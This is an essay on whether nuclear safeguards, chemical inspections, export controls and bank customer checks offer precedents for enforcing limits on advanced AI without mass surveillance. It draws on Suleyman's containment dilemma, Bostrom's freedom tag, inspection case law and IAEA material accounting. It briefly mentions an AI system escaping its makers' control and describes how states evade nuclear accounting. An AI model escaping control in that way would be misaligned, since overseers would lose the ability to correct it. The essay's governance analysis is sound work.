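# Nuclear safeguards, chemical inspections, export controls and bank customer checks as precedents for controlling AI

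## The choice between uncontrolled AI and surveillance, and the argument from precedent

Several long-standing regimes oblige states, companies and banks to let outsiders check what they do with dangerous materials, sensitive goods or money. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) count uranium and plutonium, and inspectors from another body visit chemical plants. Governments license exports that have military uses. Banks identify their customers and report the suspicious ones. These regimes serve as precedents in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI). Anyone who wants legal limits on the most advanced AI has to explain how to enforce them, and a common fear is that enforcement would require a surveillance state, one that continuously watches everyone's private activity without suspicion and without effective legal limits. The fear has some basis, since the philosopher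 Nick Bostrom has seriously considered monitoring on nearly that scale as a defence against technologies that let small groups cause mass destruction. The usual reply is that the world already runs intrusive controls on dangerous things, and that liberal states have remained liberal under them.

### Suleyman's dilemma

*The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, is the most widely read statement of the fear. It is written in Suleyman's voice. He co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, which Google bought in 2014, and started the chatbot company Inflection AI in 2022. He now leads the development of AI models at Microsoft (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*), so he builds the technology that he wants society to restrain. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on global risks, he called his opposition to giving away powerful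 future models "a bit of a total conflict of interest", but he maintained it.

The dilemma starts from Suleyman's claim that, throughout history, nearly every important technology has become cheaper and easier to use and then spread. He expects AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms) to do the same, and he thinks they will give ordinary people powers that only states used to have. His most vivid example comes from a university seminar on technology risks, where a professor described DNA synthesisers, machines that print strands of DNA. They cost a few tens of thousands of dollars and fit on a garage bench. The professor concluded that a single person today probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people". The catastrophic side of the dilemma is that if such tools spread without restriction, somebody will eventually use them to kill.

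Suleyman expects some governments to try to prevent this by slowing the spread of the new tools through authoritarian means, with a drift towards "everything and everyone being watched, all the time", which is what he means by dystopia. He thinks stopping development is unlikely, because the commercial and military value is too great for states or firms to give up alone. He also thinks it is unsafe, because he regards technologically stagnant societies as prone to collapse. That leaves a "narrow path" between openness and closure, and he thinks the chance of staying on it shrinks as the technology gets cheaper and more powerful. Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman’s The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* quotes a passage in which he says that people must walk this path "forever" and that "all it takes is one misstep".

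Suleyman calls staying on the path containment. The book's glossary defines it as the ability to monitor, curtail, control and potentially close down technologies. A longer definition, in the extract that Rowe (2025) published as *FROM THE PAGE*, adds that this ability should cover every stage of development and deployment, and should sometimes extend to preventing a technology from spreading at all. Suleyman has in mind many technical, legal and social mechanisms working at once. He opens the book with a chapter called "Containment Is Not Possible", later argues that it must be possible, and ends with ten steps towards it. These include audits of safety measures, export controls to gain time, and an AI equivalent of the nuclear treaty.

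The meaning of "containment" has since shifted a little. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) discusses both containing a system, which means securing and controlling it, and aligning it, which means making it care enough about people not to harm them. *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (The News International, 2026) reports that by late 2026 Suleyman was saying companies should not build what they cannot align. A system that might escape its makers' control is a different problem from a tool that spreads to people who misuse it. The older regimes are mainly relevant to the spread of tools, because each of them monitors people and organisations. Suleyman also emphasised this problem in 2023, when he told 80,000 Hours that the main threat to the nation-state was "the proliferation of power", and that centralised power carried an equally bad threat, authoritarianism.

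Reviewers have criticised the dilemma in two ways. One, writing for the US Air Force's Air University, thought *The Coming Wave* overstated the danger. If so, the pressure towards surveillance is also weaker. Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs (2024), in *AI's Wave*, took the danger seriously but found many of the remedies naive. They asked whether any nation or multilateral body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development.

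The dilemma also has a gap, because control requires watching everyone only if everyone has, or soon will have, the dangerous thing. If a few hundred sites hold it, a government can watch those sites. The existing regimes try to do roughly that, with one large exception.

### The four regimes

The IAEA, founded in 1957, uses nuclear safeguards to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, member states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful activities. Each state formally declares what it has and where, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. Since 1997 states have also been able to sign a voluntary Additional Protocol, which gives the agency more information and access so that it can look for undeclared activities.

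The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapon. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague have overseen the destruction of declared stockpiles. They also visit commercial plants, because many of the chemicals are dual-use, meaning that the same substance can go into a plastic or a pesticide and into a nerve agent. Any party may also demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site on another party's territory.

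Export controls restrict the sale abroad of weapons and of dual-use goods, software and technical knowledge. Exporters need a licence from national authorities for listed items. In the United States, the Commerce Department handles most dual-use items under a 2018 law whose predecessors date back to the 1940s. During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their control lists through a committee called CoCom. Since 1996, about forty states have coordinated theirs through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which is not a treaty. In October 2022, the United States extended its controls to advanced AI chips bound for China, which Suleyman described to 80,000 Hours as a declaration of economic war.

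Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to establish who their clients are, judge how risky they are, and report suspicious conduct to the authorities. American law has made banks keep records and report large cash transactions since the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes the international standards, and most countries have put them into national law. Private banks do the day-to-day monitoring, and public supervisors oversee the banks. KYC is the exception to the pattern of watching a few sites, because the rules reach practically everyone with a bank account.

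### What there is to control in AI

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model, which means feeding it enormous amounts of data and adjusting the weights until its output improves. Training a model and later running it both take processing power, known as compute. Compute comes from AI chips, specialised processors that companies install by the thousand in data centres. In 2023, Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that Inflection was running 6,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and would have 22,000 by December. He added that outsiders could use such figures to estimate roughly how large a model the company could train.

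The finished weights are different because they are a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model if they have enough chips. A company can keep its weights secret and let customers use the model over the internet, which allows it to refuse requests, watch for abuse and cut people off. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, after which it cannot take them back. This is called open release, or often open source, and it is the most literal meaning of "openness" in Suleyman's dilemma. In the same interview, Suleyman said he was glad that Meta had released its Llama 2 model this way and that open release had driven progress. He objected to doing the same with every later and stronger generation. He said it was fair for a critic to compare preventing open release to trying to stop rain by catching it in your hands.

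The hardware needed for a given ability also changes. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion weights. Three years later, according to Suleyman, developers were getting similar abilities from models with about 2 billion. He noted that the compute needed to train models had not fallen nearly as much as the compute needed to run them. Monitoring large training runs would therefore involve quite different numbers of people than monitoring everyone who uses a model.

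### The argument from precedent

Suleyman draws on precedents himself. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he cited aircraft as a technology that society has contained, with strict licensing making them "unbelievably safe". He also suggested that the thinking behind export controls on China could limit who develops the most powerful AI at home. His *Containment for AI* (2024) proposed adapting a Cold War strategy. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also draw on that period, making nonproliferation one of the three parts of a strategy for AI that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund promotes. By September 2026 Suleyman was calling on AI companies to disclose their models' capabilities to responsible third parties, though Herrera noted that it was still unclear how anyone would monitor a pact between the companies.

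Such comparisons usually come as a sentence or two. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The four regimes detected or deterred a useful share of violations.
2. They did so within limits that liberal states accept.
3. Those whom they inspected consented, and went on consenting.
4. AI resembles the things they control in the features that made this possible.

Therefore governments can enforce limits on advanced AI without a surveillance state.

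This is an argument by analogy, so true premises would make the conclusion likely but would not prove it. It also leaves open which limits on AI would be wise. Each premise needs its own evidence, because a regime could be lawful and popular but miss most cheating, or catch most of it by means that no liberal court would allow.

The evidence on how well these controls work is mostly case histories. Monitors found some violations but missed others, which were exposed by a defector, a war or a foreign intelligence service. The missed cases are especially informative because they show some of what inspectors fail to detect. Deterrence is harder to establish. A government that considers a weapons programme and drops it may leave a trace in its archives, but it will usually have had several reasons, and someone who never tries to launder money leaves no trace at all. The share of violations a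 control must stop to be useful also depends on the harm each one can do. Stopping a modest part of the flow of criminal money does some good, but with a weapon that can kill millions, a single miss may outweigh every success. Suleyman places AI in that class with his image of one misstep.

Whether the regimes stayed within liberal limits is partly a legal question. Treaties, statutes and court rulings set out what a monitor may look at, on what grounds, and who can object. The rest of the evidence is about how far officials kept to the rules in practice, what happened to the information they gathered, and how the checks burdened people who had done nothing wrong. "Accept" is also ambiguous. A court may uphold a rule that the public dislikes, and the public may put up with a rule because few people know it exists.

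Consent is easier to document, through ratifications, withdrawals, refusals of access and campaigns for repeal, but it is hard to decide whose consent should count. When the IAEA inspects a reactor, the state has signed an agreement and the operator lets the inspectors in. Bank customers agree to identity checks, but they cannot have an account otherwise. A foreign company that cannot buy a chip because Washington refused the licence has not consented at all. Suleyman's experience suggests how fragile purely voluntary oversight can be. He told 80,000 Hours that he and his colleagues spent two years setting up an outside ethics board for Google, with nine members and no legal power to block anything. It collapsed within a week of its announcement, after a dispute over one member's views.

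How closely AI resembles the things already under control depends on engineering and economics. Monitoring is easier when the controlled thing is physical, scarce, hard to copy and made by few producers, and when harmful uses look different from harmless ones. Suleyman told Axios that human control would remain possible because AI is "grounded in chips" and runs over fibre-optic cables, both of which officials can find. But *The Coming Wave* also lists four features that make the new technologies hard to contain. Their effects are asymmetric, so a small group can do disproportionate harm. They evolve very fast, so any rule that names a particular product or threshold soon goes out of date. They are "omni-use", a stronger version of dual-use, so an inspector who finds a data centre still knows little about what it is for. And, unlike uranium, they are increasingly autonomous.

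The book also contains precedents that point the other way. According to the paraphrase in P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment*, societies tried to contain the printing press, the crossbow and the flying shuttle, rulers in Japan and China tried to keep out foreign technology in general, and none of these efforts worked in the long run. Most of them aimed to reject a useful invention outright, while the four modern regimes allow reactors, chemical plants, trade and banking to operate and try to prevent their misuse. Whether limits on AI would more closely resemble the older efforts or the modern regimes depends on which AI is limited and how many people could build it.

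## What makes a monitoring regime intrusive, and what would make it oppressive

To judge whether the four regimes stay within liberal limits, we first need a way to describe how intrusive each one is. A single scale from light to heavy monitoring works badly. An IAEA inspector can enter parts of a nuclear plant that almost nobody else may see, but learns almost nothing about its workers' private lives. A bank never visits its customers' homes, but it can see whom they pay and often where they have been.

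Intrusiveness is how much a monitor sees of someone's sites, data, dealings or people, and how freely the monitor may look. It depends on whom the regime watches, what the monitors see, what prompts them to look, who they are, and what they may do with the findings.

A regime can watch states, firms or individuals. States have secrets but no personal privacy to lose, and a firm's owners chose their business. Individuals usually have the most to lose and the least choice. Monitoring a firm also exposes individuals, because an inspector who reads its records will see the names of staff and customers. Monitors may see material (such as drums of a chemical), premises, identity (who somebody is) or content (what people write, say or compute). Content is normally the most sensitive for an individual, but a chemical company might object far more to inspectors walking through its plant than to their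 reading its staff list.

An inspection can be triggered by a schedule, a lottery or suspicion. Requiring suspicion spares most people from inspection, but it lets officials choose their targets, and a search on suspicion is a kind of accusation. A fixed schedule or a lottery reaches more people without accusing anyone, and it makes harassment harder because the inspector does not choose whom to visit. It also matters whether the inspector is a technical specialist, a police officer or an employee of a private company, and whether a bad result leads to a repair order or a prison sentence. Findings can also reach agencies that had no right to collect them.

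Everyday checks differ in how many people they reach and how much they reveal. At a roadside breath-test checkpoint, police may stop every driver without suspicion and arrest some of them, but they learn little more than each driver's breath-alcohol level. A tax audit reaches few people but shows the auditor most of what they earned and spent.

### Bostrom's freedom tag

The extreme case comes from Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls (beneficial technologies) and grey ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably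 stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, and there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. Motives also vary so widely that a few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false.

Bostrom's main example is a world of "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Governments could not keep this secret for long, because physics students would rediscover it. They could not confiscate all the glass, metal and batteries either. Threats of punishment would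 not stop the apocalyptic residual, even if the police caught every culprit afterwards. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which in a country of 50 million would mean more than 50 people, each able to destroy a city. The state would have to intercept them while they were preparing, and since it could not know who they were, it would have to watch everybody.

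Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck. It carries cameras and microphones pointing in several directions and continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby, and passes anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

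Even this system has privacy protections. Software blurs intimate body parts, the system can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them, and both software and human overseers check the officers for abuse. But the tag still records nearly everything that everyone does, continuously and without needing a trigger. The protections only limit who looks at the recordings and what they do with the findings, and a later government could abolish those limits by decree and keep the cameras. Bostrom acknowledges this risk and writes of "turnkey totalitarianism". He also accepts that such monitoring could help despots resist rebellion, and that people who feel permanently on the record might become more guarded and conventional. One remedy he suggests is "structured transparency", in which the system runs only with the permission of several independent parties and each official sees only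 what a particular decision requires. He leaves open how likely this is to be achieved in practice.

Bostrom warns that a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond, while a monitoring system would take years to build, so the system might have to exist before anyone could show a need for it. He considers building it early and leaving it mostly unused, which raises the worry that someone could later turn it to oppressive use.

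He also mentions that states without universal monitoring could try the cruder measure of locking people up in advance whenever unreliable indicators put the chance of a city-destroying attack above 1 per cent. After the loss of a few great cities, he expects, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Such a policy might involve much less surveillance than the freedom tag, but it would be oppressive because officials would jail people on so little evidence.

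Some critics have read the paper as a plan to build all this. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, called Bostrom's plan a "one-size-fits-all antidote", though its author accepted in the comments that Bostrom offers only one reason for surveillance and doesn't judge whether it outweighs the reasons against. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, another essay on the forum, disputes the paper's premises, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technological development need not continue. The first point lowers the risk, but perhaps not by enough. If only one person in a hundred million wanted to cause a catastrophe, a world of eight billion would still contain about 80 such people. The second point would remove the problem if governments could agree not to develop certain technologies, which Suleyman thinks unlikely.

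A more practical objection is that few dangerous technologies resemble easy nukes, because most need something scarce that the authorities can watch instead. Bostrom largely agrees, and the first steps he proposes are modest: background checks in some laboratories, tighter know-your-customer rules for biotechnology suppliers, and DNA synthesis as a service from a few closely monitored providers instead of machines anybody can buy. These measures resemble the existing regimes, but he adds that they cover only some of the possible dangers and might work only for a time. He therefore disagrees with people who argue from precedent mostly about how often a dangerous technology will need something scarce that can be watched, and for how long.

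### Inspecting a business and searching a person

Existing law already distinguishes checks on a regulated activity from searches of a person. American courts draw this distinction under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and allows judges to issue warrants only on "probable cause". In a criminal case, that means good grounds to believe that evidence is in a particular place. Housing and safety inspectors usually have no such grounds, because they check everyone. The courts call these inspections administrative searches and judge them by looser standards than searches for evidence of crime.

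In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a San Francisco housing inspector on a routine annual visit heard that a man was living on the ground floor, which the building's permit did not allow. The man refused three times to let inspectors in without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he could insist on a warrant, but that the inspectors could get one without any reason to suspect his home in particular. Reasonable standards for inspecting the whole area, based on things like the age of its buildings, were enough.

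The city argued that such a warrant would protect nobody. The justices replied that without one, a person facing an inspector at the door cannot tell whether the law requires the visit, how far the inspector may go, or whether the inspector has any authority at all. A judge can settle those points without second-guessing the decision to inspect the area. The justices accepted the lower standard partly because nobody can see faulty wiring from the street, and partly because the inspections were "neither personal in nature nor aimed at the discovery of evidence of crime".

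*Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) applied the same rule to workplaces. Bill Barlow, who owned an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho, turned away a federal safety inspector who had no warrant. The business had come up in the agency's selection process. The Supreme Court held that the inspector needed a warrant, but again did not require suspicion of the particular firm. The government objected that it would lose the advantage of surprise, and the Court answered that a judge can issue a warrant without telling the business.

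The same judgment confirmed an exception for "closely regulated" industries, such as liquor and firearms. The justices reasoned that people who enter a trade with a long history of government supervision know to expect it, and so in effect consent. They refused to extend the exception to every firm engaged in interstate commerce, because hardly any business can avoid such commerce. This kind of consent is meaningful only if people can realistically stay out of the regulated activity.

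The Supreme Court widened the exception in *New York v. Burger* (1987). Five plainclothes police officers had entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn under a state law on vehicle dismantlers. He had neither the required licence nor the required records, and the officers checked serial numbers and found stolen cars and parts. The Court held that they needed no warrant. It set three conditions for such inspections: a substantial government interest, a real need to inspect without a warrant, and a statute regular and specific enough to substitute for a warrant by making clear to owners what to expect and limiting the inspectors' discretion.

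The decision favored the state on the last two of the five questions, allowing police officers to act as the inspectors and prosecutors to use evidence of other crimes found during inspections. Justice William Brennan dissented, arguing that the rules for dismantlers required little more than registering, paying a fee, keeping a book and allowing inspections. If that was close regulation, he wrote, few businesses in New York City would fall outside it. In *People v. Scott* (1992), New York's highest court rejected the exception under the state constitution.

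In *Burger*, the Court also repeated an earlier remark that an industry should not be exempt from warrantless inspection just because it is new, since inspectors could then never enter a new and hazardous business such as nuclear power without a warrant. Someone may eventually make that argument about AI. However, Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, sees a constitutional difference between reporting how much processing power a customer uses and opening the customer's encrypted data.

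### Necessity and proportionality in Europe

The American cases are mostly about officials seeking entry to premises, while European privacy law focuses more on the people whose information the state holds. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. Under Article 52(1), the EU or a member state may limit these rights only by law and only while respecting their essence. The limit must also be necessary and proportionate, and it must serve a recognised general interest or protect other people's rights. The European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds many countries outside the EU, contains a similar test.

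Necessity and proportionality are separate tests. A measure is necessary if it would help and nothing less intrusive would do the job as well. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS 2017), which advises EU lawmakers on privacy, calls necessity an essential requirement for any measure that involves personal data. A measure is proportionate if its benefits are large enough to justify the intrusion. For example, logging every journey that everyone makes might be the only way to catch people who travel without a ticket, and still be disproportionate.

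The EDPS's *Guidance for co-legislators on key elements of legislative proposals* (2025) collects the criteria that the EU's Court of Justice has used to judge how serious an interference is. They include the sensitivity of the data, the number of people with access, the scale of collection, whether officials could draw precise conclusions about someone's private life, whether people know about the collection, and whether it is likely to make them feel constantly watched. Most of these fit somewhere in the five questions. Secrecy does not fit neatly, and it deserves separate attention because a person who never learns of a search cannot challenge it. As a rule of thumb, the EDPS treats a measure that meets two or more criteria as probably serious, and the more serious the interference, the more detailed the rules and safeguards must be.

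The court applied this kind of reasoning in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), when it struck down an EU directive that made telecoms companies keep records of communications for possible use against serious crime. The companies did not have to keep the content of calls or messages, but the court still rejected the directive, in large part because it covered practically the whole population and had too few rules about access to the records.

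European law also gives weight to the purpose of monitoring, the subject of the fifth question. When the European Commission proposed new data rules against VAT fraud in online shopping, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) advised stating the purpose in the binding text, not just the preamble. It warned that officials might otherwise later use the same records to monitor what consumers buy.

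### A hard case: the hotel register

Los Angeles used to require its roughly 2,000 hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand. A group of motel operators and a lodging association sued in 2003, and the Supreme Court struck down the requirement 5–4 in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). It held that a hotel must be able to take its objection to a neutral decision-maker before it faces a penalty for refusing.

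The ordinance regulated hotels, but it gave the police information about guests who had broken no rule. Hotels had to record each guest's name and address, the size of the party, any car parked on the property, the arrival and departure dates, the room, the price and the method of payment. Guests who paid cash, had no reservation or stayed less than 12 hours also had to show photo identification, and the hotel recorded its number. The register contained no private correspondence, but a series of entries could still reveal that someone was having an affair, travelling for medical care or fleeing a violent spouse.

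The ordinance let ordinary police officers inspect a hotel's register whenever they chose, without suspicion, a schedule or a lottery. A hotelier who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that police could search the same hotel ten times a day for three months, find no violation, and still arrest the owner for refusing the next search. The city wanted the registers to fight crime. *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections* (2015) reports that after the ruling, the city attorney told the Los Angeles Times that the city would draft a new ordinance to continue its work against human trafficking.

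The city and the dissenting Justice Antonin Scalia argued that hotels were closely regulated, like Burger's junkyard. The majority replied that in 45 years the Court had put only four industries in that class: liquor, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards. It said that running a hotel poses no comparable inherent risk to the public. Rory Little, in *Opinion analysis*, read this as a new restriction on the exception for such industries.

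*Patel* changed less for guests than for hotels. Hotels still had to collect the same information and keep it for 90 days. An officer could still get it with a subpoena, typically a simple form that the officer can issue without probable cause. The hotel could then object or hand the register over. Guests had no say in this, partly because American courts give people little protection for information they have handed to a business, a doctrine the Supreme Court developed in cases about bank records. The ruling mainly limited when the police could demand a register and made a neutral review of the demand possible, but it left what they could see much the same.

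The guests would matter more under the European tests. A register of every hotel guest in a large city collects data on a large scale and allows fairly precise conclusions about private lives, so it would probably count as a serious interference. Lawmakers would have to state what the police may use the register for, who may read it and how long anyone may keep it. They would also have to show that on-demand access was necessary. Los Angeles had a weak case for this even by its own account, because it offered no evidence that hotels would regularly refuse to cooperate without the ordinance.

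A small change in design would make the register much more oppressive, even if it recorded the same facts. If hotels had to send each night's entries to a police database, officers could follow one person from hotel to hotel, or list everyone who had stayed near a political meeting. Officers would also no longer have to ask hoteliers for the entries, so hoteliers would have no chance to refuse.

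## Nuclear safeguards: counting material and looking for hidden sites

Nuclear safeguards rely on inspectors checking the records that plant operators keep of each batch of uranium and plutonium. Bomb material is hard to make, so a government that wants a weapon has to divert some from a civilian plant or produce it in secret. For the first two decades of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors looked almost entirely for diversion, and Iraq took advantage of that by trying to produce material in secret.

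### From declaration to inspection

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153, is a model agreement that sets out the standard terms. Treaty members without nuclear weapons sign agreements based on it. These give the agency the right and the duty to apply safeguards for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that no peaceful nuclear material goes into explosives. The agency may not pass what it learns to other governments or to the police, whereas prosecutors could use whatever officers found in the junkyard inspection in *Burger*.

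The state first describes each nuclear plant's layout, capacity and flow of material to the agency, if possible before any nuclear material arrives. Inspectors may visit to check that the plant matches the description. The agency then uses the description to divide the plant into "material balance areas", zones drawn so that everything entering or leaving can be measured. Soon after the agreement takes effect, the state also sends an initial report listing all its nuclear material. The accounts exclude mines and ore mills because the full procedures start only when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched.

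From then on the plant's operator records every change, such as a delivery, a shipment, plutonium produced in a reactor or a loss in an accident. The state reports these changes to the agency within 30 days of the end of the month. From time to time the operator also takes a physical inventory by counting, weighing or sampling everything on hand, and the state reports how the result compares with the records. The operator must keep the records for at least five years.

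Inspectors compare the state's reports with the plant's records, and the records with the material itself. They count items, weigh containers, take radiation readings and send samples to the agency's own laboratory, often choosing at random what to measure. National laboratories in several countries analyse samples too, partly to reassure states that nobody is skewing the results.

### How much material, and how soon

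Inspectors cannot investigate every missing gram, so the agency set a threshold called the significant quantity. The IAEA's 2022 glossary of safeguards terms defines it as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. The threshold is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent uranium-235. Enrichment raises that share, and uranium counts as highly enriched from 20 per cent. The thresholds allow for losses during manufacture, so they differ from a critical mass, the least material that can sustain a chain reaction.

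The agency also needs to notice a diversion in time to respond. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) lists the timeliness goals the agency used to set its inspection schedules. The table shows these goals alongside the glossary's estimates of how long a prepared state would need to turn each material into metal weapon parts.

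| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Timeliness goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

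The estimates are pessimistic in assuming that the state already has the workshops, has practised with substitute metals and has finished the bomb's other components. Even so, the goals for the most dangerous materials allow more time than the estimates do. A state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have the parts ready before the next monthly visit, so inspections would deter it mostly through the threat of exposure soon afterwards.

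### Material unaccounted for

At the end of each accounting period, the inspectors want to know whether the material on hand matches the books. The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the start of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the physical inventory the operator found at the end. The expression in brackets is the amount the plant should have at the end.

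At an ordinary power reactor, the fuel comes in separate assemblies that inspectors can count. Material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other figure means that somebody has made a mistake or an item is missing. But in a plant that handles material as liquid or powder, some of it sticks in pipes and every measurement is slightly off, so MUF is almost never exactly zero. It can even be negative, which means that the plant measured more material than its records show.

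The worst case is reprocessing, which dissolves spent fuel and extracts the plutonium. Suppose a large plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, takes in 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. According to its books, it should have 400 kg left, but the operator finds 388 kg. The missing 12 kg is one and a half significant quantities. The glossary gives 1 per cent as the expected uncertainty of a plutonium balance at a reprocessing plant, a value that the agency derived from operating experience in the 1970s. One per cent of 8,000 kg is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A 12 kg discrepancy is well within that uncertainty, so the balance alone cannot show whether 12 kg was stolen.

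The 80 kg is a standard deviation, so a loss of more than ten bombs' worth of material can go undetected. If the errors follow a bell curve and the agency tolerates one false alarm in twenty, it has to set the alarm at about 132 kg missing. A state that took 8 kg over the year would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent. The chance would reach 95 per cent only if the state took roughly 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

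Balancing the books more often helps against a sudden theft. A plant that did it monthly would process about 667 kg between balances, and an uncertainty of 1 per cent on that is less than 7 kg. But a government could still take two-thirds of a kilogram each month, and an instrument that reads slightly high in January will probably read slightly high in June, so the errors do not cancel out. Carlson and colleagues report that the agency and groups of states drew up special guidelines for large reprocessing plants because accounting alone could not detect the loss of one significant quantity in a year. Material is easier to account for at other plants, where the expected uncertainty is 0.2 per cent for enrichment and 0.5 per cent for making plutonium fuel.

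### Seals and cameras

The agency watches for plutonium being moved as well as for missing material, because anyone stealing it has to move it. Inspectors put seals on containers, stores and reactor covers so that opening them leaves a trace. They install cameras where fuel has to pass, and radiation monitors that help them interpret the pictures. Some newer systems measure material automatically while the plant is running and send the data to the agency over a secure link.

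If a seal is intact and the camera shows no unexplained activity, inspectors can rely on their last measurement of the contents instead of repeating it. Seals and cameras also help make up for the limits of the accounts, because a government hoping to hide a theft within the 80 kg of normal error must still get the plutonium out of the building through a watched exit.

The statistical error does not shrink. An intact seal does not prove that the original measurement was right, and a camera on the door will not record material leaving through a pipe that the designers left off the plans. This is one reason inspectors check plants during construction. The glossary lists other tricks, including dummy fuel assemblies, false records, tampering with the equipment, and borrowing material from another plant for the day of the inspection. To counter borrowing, the agency coordinates some of its checks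 across a state's plants. When it has to use the operator's instruments, it needs ways to confirm that the readings are genuine. None of these measures is foolproof, but a state has to defeat several at once and keep its story consistent for years.

The cameras record nuclear workers at their jobs, which is a modest intrusion. Inspectors look at the workers in the footage only to see whether they are moving fuel.

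### What inspectors may not do

Under the model agreement, inspectors on a routine visit have access only to the plant's records and to "strategic points" that the agency and the state have agreed in advance. They normally give their names and a week's notice, or 24 hours' notice at the most sensitive plants, but they may make some routine visits unannounced, at random. The state may send escorts as long as they do not delay the inspectors. Inspectors may not operate equipment or give orders to the staff.

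A state can also refuse an individual inspector. The agency proposes each one by name, nationality and grade, and the state has 30 days to answer, though it may withdraw its acceptance later. If a state keeps refusing, the agency's 35-country Board of Governors can take up the matter. The rule lets governments keep out suspected spies, but it also lets an uncooperative government remove an inspector for being effective.

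Routine inspection is capped at a number of inspector-days a year, each giving one inspector access for up to eight hours. Each reactor adds 50 inspector-days to a state's allowance. For plants handling plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the ceiling is 30 times the square root of the plant's inventory or annual throughput, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms". For plutonium, an effective kilogram is an ordinary kilogram. The plant with 8,000 kg a year would have a ceiling of about 2,680 inspector-days, enough for seven inspectors every day of the year. A site with no more than five effective kilograms gets at most one routine visit a year. The ceilings keep the inspection burden roughly in line with the danger, and they are generous at the plants that matter most.

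The rules also protect commercial secrets. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs. If a design is especially sensitive, inspectors can study it on the state's premises without taking a copy. A state may also ask for a special accounting zone around a secret process, so that inspectors can measure the material going in and out without needing to learn what happens inside.

A state can usually take a dispute to a tribunal of three arbitrators. The main exception is a finding by the Board that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. The Board must give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, but it can report the case to the United Nations Security Council without proving a diversion. A government therefore gains little by obstructing inspectors to keep them from finding evidence, at least if the Council is willing to act.

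### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had a full safeguards agreement. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave the IAEA extensive rights to search the country, and its inspectors found a large nuclear weapons programme that Iraq had never declared. Hirsch (2004), in *The IAEA Additional Protocol*, describes facilities all over the country, where Iraqi scientists had tried three ways of enriching uranium. They had also separated a little plutonium. Some of the work took place at the Tuwaitha research centre, very close to a reactor that the IAEA was inspecting.

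Before the war, analysts thought Iraq needed at least four or five years to produce enough material for a bomb. Afterwards David Kay, who had led IAEA inspections, told the US Senate that it had been only 12 to 18 months away. This was a forecast, since none of the three methods had yet produced usable bomb material. Inspectors also found plans for a quicker option, a crash programme using highly enriched uranium already under safeguards at Tuwaitha.

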